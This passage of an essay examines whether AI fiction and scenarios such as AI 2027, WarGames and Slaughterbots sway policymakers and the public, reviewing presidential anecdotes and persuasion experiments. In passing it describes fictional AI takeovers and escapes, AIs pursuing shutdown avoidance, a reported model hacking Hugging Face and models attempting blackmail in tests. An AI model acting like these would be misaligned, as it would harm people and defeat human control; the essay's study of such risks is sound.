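The best-known argument against learning from fiction is in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* by Yudkowsky (2007), who also writes fiction. He complains that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people began by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They treated these stories like historical cases from another planet, even though they didn't think the stories were true. For example, someone would ask "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if the war had really happened.

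Yudkowsky's first objection is that storytellers can't express uncertainty, because they have to pick one outcome where a forecaster can divide probability among several. He illustrates this with a parody in which a man carries a weapon aboard an alien spacecraft, and the weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent.

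He also argues that starting from a film skips most of the work. Suppose possible futures differ in ten yes-or-no details, such as whether robots form armies and whether any humans survive. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, futures. Evidence that rules out half of the remaining ones is worth one "bit", so after eight bits there are

1,024 / 2⁸ = 4

futures left, and it is sensible to discuss one of them by name. Anyone who opens by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one of the 1,024 because a studio filmed it. (Yudkowsky's own figures are 100 bits and 98.) Even a person who answers "no" has spent the conversation on robot armies, and may never get to the other 1,023.

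Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. In a discussion of whether brain implants would make people much cleverer, somebody cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel who had implants but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

This argument is convincing against counting invented events as evidence, but less convincing against using them as prompts. Yudkowsky thinks the worst harm is that other people's imaginations replace our own, but Bacigalupi's story had the opposite effect on Calo, who went on to think about actual law. Much depends on what readers do next, and the people who annoyed Yudkowsky did not think beyond the film.

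Critics have since made the same argument against Yudkowsky. In a long 2025 story he wrote, two robots called Klurl and Trapaucius debate whether early humans could ever become dangerous, and Klurl's speculations keep matching what humans turned out to be like. A defender pointed out that the speculations are true of humans. A critic replied that Klurl is still invented, and that an author who knows how history went can give a character as many correct guesses as he likes. I think the critic is right. The facts about humans can support an argument about how minds develop, but Klurl's correct guesses can't show that anyone could have predicted those facts.

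### What a good plot leaves out

Some mistakes are much more common in fiction than others because plots need similar things. One is to portray a dangerous AI as an enemy with feelings. The Entity, the AI in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), schemes and holds grudges, and since an AI is hard to film, it also has a human henchman to show malice on screen. A viewer may conclude that an AI without malice is safe. But the AIs in the race ending of *AI 2027* kill people who are in the way, without hating them.

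Another distortion is the hero whose choice decides everything. In *Dead Reckoning*, governments compete to control the Entity while Tom Cruise's character tries to destroy it. The race for control is believable and probably the most useful part of the film for a policymaker, but the rescue by one agent and a few friends isn't believable. In *WarGames*, the teenager helps to stop the war by getting the military's computer to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games can't be won, and nobody has to change a procedure or pass a law. The War Zone calls the computer's conclusion, "The only winning move is not to play," the film's most memorable line.

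One person does sometimes matter as much as films suggest. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. But he was on duty because an institution had assigned a human to assess such warnings, and films rarely show anyone arguing for that job to exist.

People who work on AI safety don't entirely avoid this distortion when they write fiction. *Red Heart*, a 2025 novel by the alignment researcher Max Harms, is set in a secret Chinese project to build an AI that accepts correction from humans. How to build such an AI is a real research problem and an unusual subject for a thriller. But the book is also a spy story, so an unusual amount depends on one infiltrator. Even the plot of *AI 2027*, which isn't fiction in the way a novel is, depends on a 6–4 vote.

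The third distortion is that humanity's defeat comes late or not at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yudkowsky quotes, pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, since they wouldn't be much fun to watch. To use invented numbers, suppose that 90 of 100 possible AI takeovers would be over within a day and only ten would leave time for a resistance. If studios film only those ten, every film has a resistance, and a lifelong filmgoer could think the chance of one is close to 100 per cent when it is really 10 per cent.

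The story of Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a better guide to motives than to timing. Sable is indifferent to people rather than cruel, and no hero stops it. Yet its takeover is slow enough to fill several chapters. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Sable needs humans to keep the power stations and factories running until robots can do it. That is reasonable, but a writer who needed a longer story would have chosen the same argument, so the slow plot is not further evidence for it. Events move faster in the essayist Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). A researcher leaves an experiment running, and the AI escapes onto the internet before anyone understands what has happened. Gwern linked many of the steps to real research papers, which helps readers check those steps but not judge how likely the whole sequence is.

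Slow harm is hard to dramatise. The gradual loss of control in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, for example, has no villain and no obvious last scene. Finn complains that popular ideas about AI still come from stories about killer robots and godlike machines, while real systems already sift job applications and assess loans. He and some colleagues studied how recent science fiction depicts AI and found that readers often couldn't tell who owned a system or how far its control extended, which are the first things a regulator would have to ask.

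E. M. Forster wrote *The Machine Stops* (1909) long before computers, yet it avoids more of these distortions than most films about AI. In the story, people live underground and depend on a machine for everything. The music develops a strange noise and the bath water begins to smell. People complain to a committee, then get used to it, and eventually the machine breaks down completely. The machine has no motives, the one man who sees the danger can't stop it, and the institution responsible keeps reassuring everybody.

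### Fiction written for officials

Some writers set out to influence policy, including P. W. Singer and August Cole, who call their method "useful fiction". Their novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015) describes a war between the United States and China. Its weapons already existed or were being developed, and hundreds of endnotes give the evidence. Montgomery and Nelson report that Singer wanted to help the United States win future wars. Singer and Cole have since written stories for military organisations, and their second novel, *Burn-In* (2020), pairs an FBI agent with a police robot.

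The endnotes are an improvement on ordinary thrillers, because an officer can look up a weapon and find out whether it works. But accurate endnotes aren't evidence that a war would go as it does in the book, since real weapons can appear in a battle that would never happen.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology. They showed it at a United Nations meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons. In the film, a cheerful executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. At the end, Russell appears as himself and asks for a ban on such weapons.

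The drones in *Slaughterbots* have no wishes and people choose their targets, so the film avoids the idea of a malicious machine. It also names an action and the people who could take it, which *AI 2027* mostly didn't. But it shares a weakness that Vitalik Buterin found in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the attackers improve and the defenders don't. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who studies autonomous weapons, objected that armies were already working on defences against small drones and that even netting would stop some of them. Russell and several colleagues replied that people couldn't spend their lives behind nets. The talks in Geneva had produced no ban by the end of 2025, though little of that failure can be blamed on the film.

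Scientists also try to influence other people's films. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in Hollywood, calls this the "WarGames effect". In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan*, he says scientists advised on the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* partly to stop people giggling at the danger. He compares such films to the last ghost in *A Christmas Carol*, who shows Scrooge a future he can still prevent.

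Finn asks for more hopeful stories. At a workshop he once helped run, experts on nuclear weapons could hardly imagine a world without them. His centre brings engineers, social scientists and writers together for a day or two to invent a future, including its timeline and points of friction, and then publishes stories and essays about it. Experts will suggest changes there that they wouldn't dare put in a journal article. This seems a good way to find goals but is a poor way to find out whether they are achievable, because the same freedom lets participants ignore the people who would block those changes.

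Officials can also act on a story that is wrong. Montgomery and Nelson report that Bill Clinton increased spending on defences against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about an engineered virus, although its biology was implausible. The money may still have been well spent, but a novel with bad biology could as easily have led him to fund the wrong defences.

### Reagan and *The Day After*

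In *The Day After*, a television film that ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983, a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the area around Lawrence, Kansas. In the popular account, Reagan saw it, changed his mind about nuclear war, and later signed a 1987 treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a class of missiles.

Reagan saw *The Day After* about six weeks before it aired and wrote in his diary that it was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed". People who quote that line often leave out the reaction he went on to describe, which was that America had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. That was already his policy, and new American missiles began arriving in West Germany a few days after the broadcast.

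Reagan had strong feelings about nuclear weapons well before he saw the film. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes a briefing on the American war plan before he took office, and a crash course in November 1981 on how he would command a nuclear war, part of it aboard a flying command post. In a March 1983 speech, he asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by building missile defences. An article in War on the Rocks cites declassified minutes from December 1984 that give his goal as eliminating all nuclear weapons. He had seen the film by then, so the evidence for his earlier views is the 1983 speech rather than the minutes.

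There is also a rival explanation for Reagan's interest in talking to Moscow. After reading intelligence about the 1983 war scare, he concluded that Soviet leaders might really be afraid of the United States and wanted to meet them face to face, according to papers published by the National Security Archive (2013). No Soviet leader was willing to go as far as he wanted until Gorbachev took power in 1985.

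One popular piece of evidence for the film's influence is a telegram that Reagan supposedly sent its director, Nicholas Meyer, crediting the film with a part in the arms talks, but Meyer has said that no such telegram existed. Reagan's diary shows that the film upset him, but he already feared nuclear war. The film probably made that fear more vivid, and I don't see good evidence that it changed a decision.

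### Reagan and *WarGames*

The evidence that *WarGames* influenced policy is much stronger. Reagan saw it at Camp David the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks, he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Kaplan, who drew on interviews and papers in Reagan's presidential library, argues that Reagan's question led to America's first national policy on computer security, the directive NSDD-145.

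The dates suggest that the film joined a process already under way:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1967 | Ware warns in a paper that outsiders could break into networked computers |
| 1972 | Testers take control of a military intelligence system from a distant terminal |
| November 1977 | President Carter issues a directive on protecting telecommunications |
| January 1981 | The Defense Department opens a Computer Security Center |
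| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames* |
| 8 June 1983 | Reagan questions Vessey |
| 29 August 1983 | A White House working group first meets to rewrite Carter's directive |
| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145 |

According to a CIA routing note from September 1983, filed with a draft called *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a member of the National Security Council's staff had called the working group together. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had prepared a first draft. Neither the note nor the draft mentions the film. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives other reasons for the policy, namely that computers and telephone networks were merging and that foreign countries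 were already exploiting both.

The missing mention proves little, since officials rarely cite films in classified directives. According to the note, adding computers significantly changed the scope of what had been a telecommunications policy, and the NSA's role was controversial. If Reagan's question had mattered, we would expect computers to be added, and they were, within three months. But the NSA had been worrying about computers for years and might have added them anyway. I suspect the government would have replaced Carter's directive without the film, perhaps later and with less attention from the president.

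Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that congressional committees screened clips from *WarGames* while considering the first federal laws against hacking, and described it as realistic. The film clearly helped legislators picture the crime, but they also had a real example from the summer of its release, when the FBI caught a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

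Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched *WarGames* with the Reagans, agrees that the film stayed on the president's mind but denies that films changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. This doesn't contradict Kaplan, whose claim is about computer security. Weinberg was also loyal to Reagan and had a reason to play down the influence of films on him.

As a warning about AI, *WarGames* seems to have changed very little. Lasker says its message was to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and the plot begins with the military handing launch decisions to a computer. The response, NSDD-145, is about spies and hackers instead. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, claims that both superpowers later took systems offline and put more people in charge of them, but he offers no evidence.

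Reagan nonetheless used the film well. He asked someone who could find out whether its plot was possible, and people who knew how the NSA broke into Soviet systems provided the answer. Ware had been giving the same warning for sixteen years, and it reached Reagan because two screenwriters had phoned Ware.

### Biden and the Entity

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. That day the Associated Press published an interview with Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who had watched the Mission: Impossible film *Dead Reckoning* with the president at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden hadn't been worried about AI before the film, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in it.

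Reed's remark implies that Biden was already worried. Other outlets quoted it but gave the film more credit than Reed did. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order. *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023) reported that the screening had particularly alarmed Biden. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, contradicted Reed's remark.

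The rest of the interview suggests that the film was unimportant. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) describes months of preparation, including two Cabinet discussions and two meetings of Biden's science advisers. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from three seconds of recording. These led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated content, which has no obvious connection with the film's AI, a machine that sinks a submarine. In June, weeks before the film opened, he was already telling campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed to explain the issue. The order also built on promises from AI companies that the White House announced nine days after the film's American release and must have started negotiating earlier.

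The documents show that the policy was well advanced before Biden could have seen the film at a cinema. The only evidence that the film influenced him is one remark by an aide who was publicising the order. It may have added to his sense of urgency, but there is no sign that it added a clause to the order, and he would almost certainly have signed an order without seeing it.

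## What experiments and the record show about readers

Reagan kept a diary and an aide described Biden's reaction, so historians can debate how a film affected each of them. Most readers of *AI 2027* left no comparable record, so evidence about them has to come mainly from experiments in which researchers gave other people different, mostly much shorter texts.

A text can get readers' attention, change their beliefs, change which policies they support, or change their decisions. A state senator might open an email about AI, come to think that AI could escape human control, favour a law to prevent that, and then vote for one. The senator could also lose interest at any point. Researchers know far more about clicks and survey answers than about votes, because clicks and answers are much easier to collect.

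No published experiment seems to have tested *AI 2027*. Perhaps the nearest is the pilot behind *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, in which 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of the forum LessWrong estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between America and China. About half first considered a hypothetical crisis, and 38 per cent of these authorised a military strike. The crisis seems to have raised their estimates of cooperation, but if it had no effect, a difference that large would still turn up by chance about one time in 25. Results from 42 well-informed volunteers are also a poor guide to how other people would respond.

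### Getting a legislator to click

The best evidence on politicians is about attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff partnered with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar about AI. Some also told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control group's emails added only a description of the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and one about ethics.

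Schiff and Schiff then measured engagement by counting who clicked on the links and who registered for the webinar or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 34 per cent over the control emails, and expert information raised it by 28 per cent. These increases are relative, so if, hypothetically, 100 of every 1,000 control offices had responded, about 134 would have responded to a story and 128 to expert information. That difference is too small to show that stories work better, and Schiff and Schiff conclude only that they work as well.

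Even that result was surprising, because people who advise governments on AI usually assume that legislators want technical expertise. Emails about ethics also did as well as emails about competition, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices responded more in states that hadn't yet passed laws on AI, which suggests that outreach works best before a legislature takes a position. Well-staffed legislatures also responded more than those that meet for a month a year, where legislators have the least help.

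The experiment does not show whether stories affect votes, and a click may only mean that a legislator's assistant was curious. The stories were also brief, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when legislators probably received fewer emails warning about AI. A think tank could fairly cite the experiment to defend opening an email with a story, but it is weak evidence for writing a long story.

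### Losing yourself in a story

Psychologists have a theory about why a longer story might have more effect on the people who read it, based on narrative transportation, a reader's absorption in a story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) contrasts this with weighing an argument, which people do by checking it against their own opinions and knowledge. Absorbed readers focus their attention, feelings and mental images on the story's events, so facts that contradict the story come to mind less easily. The events may also feel a little like the reader's own experience, and the reader may adopt beliefs from characters they like.

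Green and Brock measured absorption by asking readers to rate 15 statements, such as "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended", from 1 to 7. Their first three experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. In the first experiment, with 97 people, and the third, with 274, more absorbed readers held more of the beliefs that the story implied. In the second, with 69 people, more absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the story.

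These results could also mean that beliefs caused absorption, since people who already thought the world was dangerous might have found the murder more gripping. In their fourth experiment, Green and Brock gave 258 people a different story, about a boy and a dog stranded on the ice, and told some of them to read it in a way that made absorption harder. Those readers' beliefs followed the story less closely. This is much better evidence that absorption changes beliefs, but the experiment only made readers less absorbed than usual, so it doesn't show what a more gripping story would achieve.

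Green and Brock also told some readers that a story was fact and others that it was fiction. The label generally made no difference to how absorbed they were or what they believed afterwards. If this holds for stories about AI, calling the tale of Sable fiction does less to keep it from changing readers' beliefs than its authors might suppose, and the claim of "predictive accuracy" on the front page of *AI 2027* may matter less than how exciting the plot is.

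Later research has complicated the theory. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, review evidence that attention rises and falls with the suspense, and that absorbed people think more about themselves and the real world. They also expect absorption to break down when a story contradicts the reader's own experience, because the reader then becomes critical. An AI researcher who spends the day fixing broken training runs might well react to *AI 2027* this way.

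Green and Appel define a story as having characters, events that unfold over time, and causes that connect those events. *AI 2027* has plenty of events and causal links but hardly any people. Its most developed character is probably an AI, Agent-4. That may be enough, since a character can be an animal or a machine, but Agent-4 may not affect readers the way a murdered child does.

### What people believe about AI afterwards

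Stories about AI seem to raise more concern when they focus on a single victim. In an experiment led by Tabi Ward in 2024, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of a chemical weapon. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics about the whole problem. All the stories made people more concerned about AI, but those about a single victim had a larger effect. Readers also found the single-victim stories more vivid, and this difference accounted statistically for the difference in concern.

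Three of the four topics came from real news reports. The fourth, a chemical weapon, was set in a hypothetical future, and the version with a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent was the most compelling of all. An invented future can therefore worry people as much as a real event, at least for a few minutes. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, biological weapons kill nearly everyone, but the story doesn't follow anyone who dies. It could have included a victim, but that would have made the scene seem more probable without giving readers any new reason to expect it.

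Texts about extinction can also change beliefs without describing a victim or even telling a story. In an earlier study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video about AI and human extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. But the study had no control group, and people who answer the same question just before and just after a frightening video can easily guess how the researchers expect their answers to change.

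Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had the same problem with what they called their Doomsday packet. Its seven or eight pages contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on AI models that tried blackmail in simulated tests. After reading it, 97 Americans thought AI was worse for society and had less faith in safety testing. Their beliefs about losing control of AI, which the packet was largely about, did not clearly change.

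Changes in the questionnaire may be part of the reason. Before the reading, one question about control was whether AI can influence people's opinions, which almost anyone might accept. Afterwards, one was whether people might become unable to turn off an advanced AI. A reader could become more worried and still agree less with the second statement than with the first. The questions about safety testing also changed. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, so that result is the most trustworthy.

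The packet was a side test in a study by Hou and colleagues. Their main experiment compared descriptions of AI that used humanlike verbs, such as "think" and "decide", with plainer versions. The wording made little or no difference. This is mildly reassuring about Alexander's livelier rewrite of *AI 2027*, because it suggests that people respond more to a text's content than to its style. But replacing "processes" with "thinks" changes a text much less than turning a report into a story does.

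*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, recruited between February and June 2024. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group in each experiment saw no headlines.

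The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The effect is modest, but people saw only five headlines. People remained more worried about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had seen.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested a common complaint about writing like *AI 2027*, that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does. They found no consistent sign of this. In the first experiment, headlines about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing present harms. In the second, people who had read such headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests,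 and it did not appear in the third experiment.

This is good evidence that one person can worry about both things at once. Critics who make the complaint could reply that their main concern is how institutions divide limited resources, such as a legislature's days in session or a charity's budget. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't measure that. If a story about superintelligence persuades a committee to spend its year on treaties, the committee may have no time left for facial recognition, even if every member would say in a survey that facial recognition matters.

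### Readers who build AI

AI experts are a harder audience, and a more important one for writers who hope to influence decisions inside AI companies. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. Of the 111 who responded, 87 continued past the reading stage. Participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts.

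One text was an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional account of the near future. Another, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind *Slaughterbots*, explained why AI might be hard to align. The third was Bill Joy's older warning about technology, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. After reading, the experts were very slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no significant difference between the texts.

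The study was too small to find anything except a very large difference. Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. When they compare two groups of n people each, the smallest effect they can detect that reliably, in standard deviations, is roughly

smallest effect = 2.8 × √(2 / n)

With about 22 people per text, Field's study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.84 standard deviations or more, which would be a huge effect for a few minutes of reading. With 300 people per text, the threshold would be 0.23. Knowing each expert's prior views lowers the threshold somewhat, but a vivid text could easily have a useful effect that the study missed.

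It also isn't a very good test of stories, because *Situational Awareness* is mostly an essay about trend lines. Several of the experts' written complaints were about extrapolation. One expert pointed out that, by the same reasoning, transistors would eventually be smaller than physics allows. Another objected to "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Both sound like the critical reading that Green and Appel expect from people whose own experience contradicts a text. Russell's excerpt got the most favourable ratings, though Field can't say whether this was because of Russell's arguments or his reputation.

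Field thinks many experts are sceptical because they haven't come across the basic ideas. For example, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term means that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Experts who knew the idea better were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who are already worried have more reason to read about such things. *AI 2027* illustrates the idea at length through Agent-4. Nobody has tested whether a sceptical engineer would learn it from there or stop reading on reaching jargon such as "neuralese".

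### From worry to policy

The date in the title of *AI 2027* is a large part of what makes it alarming. In March 2024, two political scientists, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, tested on 2,440 American adults whether people who expect AI sooner are more likely to want the government to act. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, they gave people different dates for human-level AI, starting with 2026. The shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that support for retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income hardly changed.

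Those are policies for unemployment, so the experiment doesn't show how a near date affects support for slowing AI down. It does suggest that a date by itself isn't enough. Perhaps people need to feel that the event would happen to them.

Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues tried to produce that feeling with *The As-If Machine*, the system that helps people write stories about their own lives under some policy risk. Neither of their two experiments, which they published in October 2026, concerned AI risk. In the first, 1,007 Americans took part, and those who used the system wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, with 894 people, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared them with people who read a ready-made story on the same subject, and with people who used the system to write about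 something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects in standard deviations:

| What the researchers measured | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Reading a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Writing about something irrelevant | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Reading a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
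| Support for the policy | Writing about something irrelevant | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

When people wrote about their own lives, both risks felt closer to them by nearly the same amount. That isn't very surprising, since one question was whether they could imagine the effects on themselves, and they had just spent six or seven minutes doing so. But policy support rose strongly only for satellites. Compared with the ready-made story, the personal one would move an average person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 71st for satellite security, but only the 56th for science funding.

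Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In both experiments, the effects tended to be larger among people who knew less about the subject. The team also used more policy questions, and more sensitive ones, in the second experiment, which could explain part of the gap. It looked for other explanations but found little support for them. If settled opinions explain the gap, stories about AI risk may already be losing some of their effect, because AI is now constantly in the news.

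The experiments also complicate the theory of transportation. Most of the effect on policy support came through people's sense that the risk touched their own lives. Being absorbed in the story added to the effect, but not without that sense. The researchers didn't randomly assign either factor, so this is only suggestive. It is still a bad sign for *AI 2027*, whose characters include spies, executives and 300,000 copies of Agent-4, but nobody whose life resembles the reader's.

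Making a story personal had drawbacks too. Some participants became so involved in their own medical problem that they stopped thinking about science funding as a policy. In the satellite experiment, more than a third of the useful complaints were that the events weren't believable, and one person found the story "a bit too doomsday". A personal version of the race ending would probably draw that complaint often.

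Campaigners have drawn the stronger conclusion that they should talk about something else. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person was shown four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times so that they saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did very well, while those about existential risk came last overall.

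Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about events unlike anything they have experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues apply the second explanation to *AI 2027*, arguing that readers with no feel for exponential growth will find its pace unrealistic. They also argue that the media attention it received doesn't automatically lead to public action. Both claims are plausible, but they didn't test them.

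Their method may also make messages about existential risk look less persuasive than they are. When people have to choose between messages, one comes last even if every message works. If a warning about jobs would persuade 50 people in a hundred to sign a petition and a warning about extinction would persuade 45, the extinction warning would look like a failure in this test. The messages were also so short that the results don't show how a long story about extinction would do. The one storytelling message they single out, about a chatbot therapist who made someone doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the result for the whole mental-health theme. But a single sentence leaves little room for a plot, while the climate cartoon about Annie, which did get people to give money, ran for five minutes.

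Real events may be more persuasive than either approach. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. In July 2026, the firm argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the firm replaced this argument with the story of the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the later warnings as fearmongering.

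Engagious is a message-testing company, gives no sample size, and changed other parts of the script at the same time, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect. A result from the first round may be more useful. Participants supported all six proposed safety policies, including a way to switch off AI in an emergency, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the same is true of voters generally, campaigners for such laws can spend less effort persuading people that AI might kill everyone. But people probably do need to believe this before they will support a plan that requires as much sacrifice as a ten-year slowdown.

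### Who read *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks, by its team's count. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later turned the story into a YouTube video that several million people watched. These numbers are very large for policy writing. They measure only attention, and only roughly, because a visitor who stopped reading at the story's mid-2025 section counts the same as one who read both endings and the supplement on compute.

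The most important known reader is Vice President Vance. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, who had recently hosted Kokotajlo on his podcast, Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper and that the subject worried him. He was less worried about jobs, and pointed out that cash machines hadn't done away with bank tellers. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

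Vance read the story, and it may have added to his worries, although he could have had them already. He was still unsure whether he could follow its warning, and his answer about a pause doesn't show that the story changed his view of policy. His answer is close to the argument that the story's Oversight Committee weighs in October 2027, which the story presents as the reason six members vote for the option that leads to disaster. In July 2025, the administration published America's AI Action Plan, which Trippenbach and colleagues regard as favouring faster AI development over reducing its risks.

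Dean Ball, a policy writer who generally favours rapid AI progress, helped draft that plan. He had read *AI 2027* before publication and liked it, by the team's account, and he joined the White House that spring. His case shows how a reader can admire a scenario, take it seriously and still recommend something its authors wouldn't.

There is less evidence that *AI 2027* influenced Congress. Congressional staffers have played the team's tabletop exercise, which presumably leaves a stronger impression than an email. But no bill or vote seems traceable to the scenario, and by 2026 legislators had plenty of other reasons to think about AI. It could still have had an influence that is hard to see. For example, a staffer reviewing a draft security law might remember the theft of Agent-2's weights and never mention where the idea came from.

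It isn't obvious whom a scenario like *AI 2027* is meant for. Alexander hopes to reach the researchers who will decide whether AI systems think in neuralese. Those readers may want the compute supplement more than the plot, and reaching a few hundred of them might matter more than drawing a million visitors. Voters seem to respond to victims and to risks that feel close, which *AI 2027* mostly lacks. Politicians might read all of it and, like Vance, come away with a question about China that they can't answer from the story.

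Audience self-selection is also a problem. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a March 2026 talk at Harvard, where Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then answered objections from Kestin and questions from the audience. Of about 180 people there, 89 filled in the survey both before and after. They gave a conditional forecast of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies could develop it largely without interference.

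The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent. That sounds dramatic, but people were choosing between seven broad bands and the middle person moved up by one. The average rose by only six points, and 61 per cent of the audience didn't change their answer at all. The less people had heard about the subject beforehand, the more likely they were to raise their estimate:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it the same | Lowered it |
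|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The study had no control group and the speaker was one of its two authors, so it can't show how much of the change was persuasion and how much was politeness. The experts' row describes only two people who changed their minds. But the pattern fits the experiments on science funding and satellites, where people who knew less also tended to change their views more.

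Only 16 of the 89 audience members had heard little or nothing about the danger before they came, and the audience's median estimate was already 50 per cent at the start. Newcomers were the easiest to persuade, but few of them attended. The readers of a long website about superintelligence are probably a similar crowd. The YouTube video is more likely to have reached people who had never thought about the subject, but nobody seems to have asked them what they believed before and after watching it.

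## Whether a story can bring about what it describes

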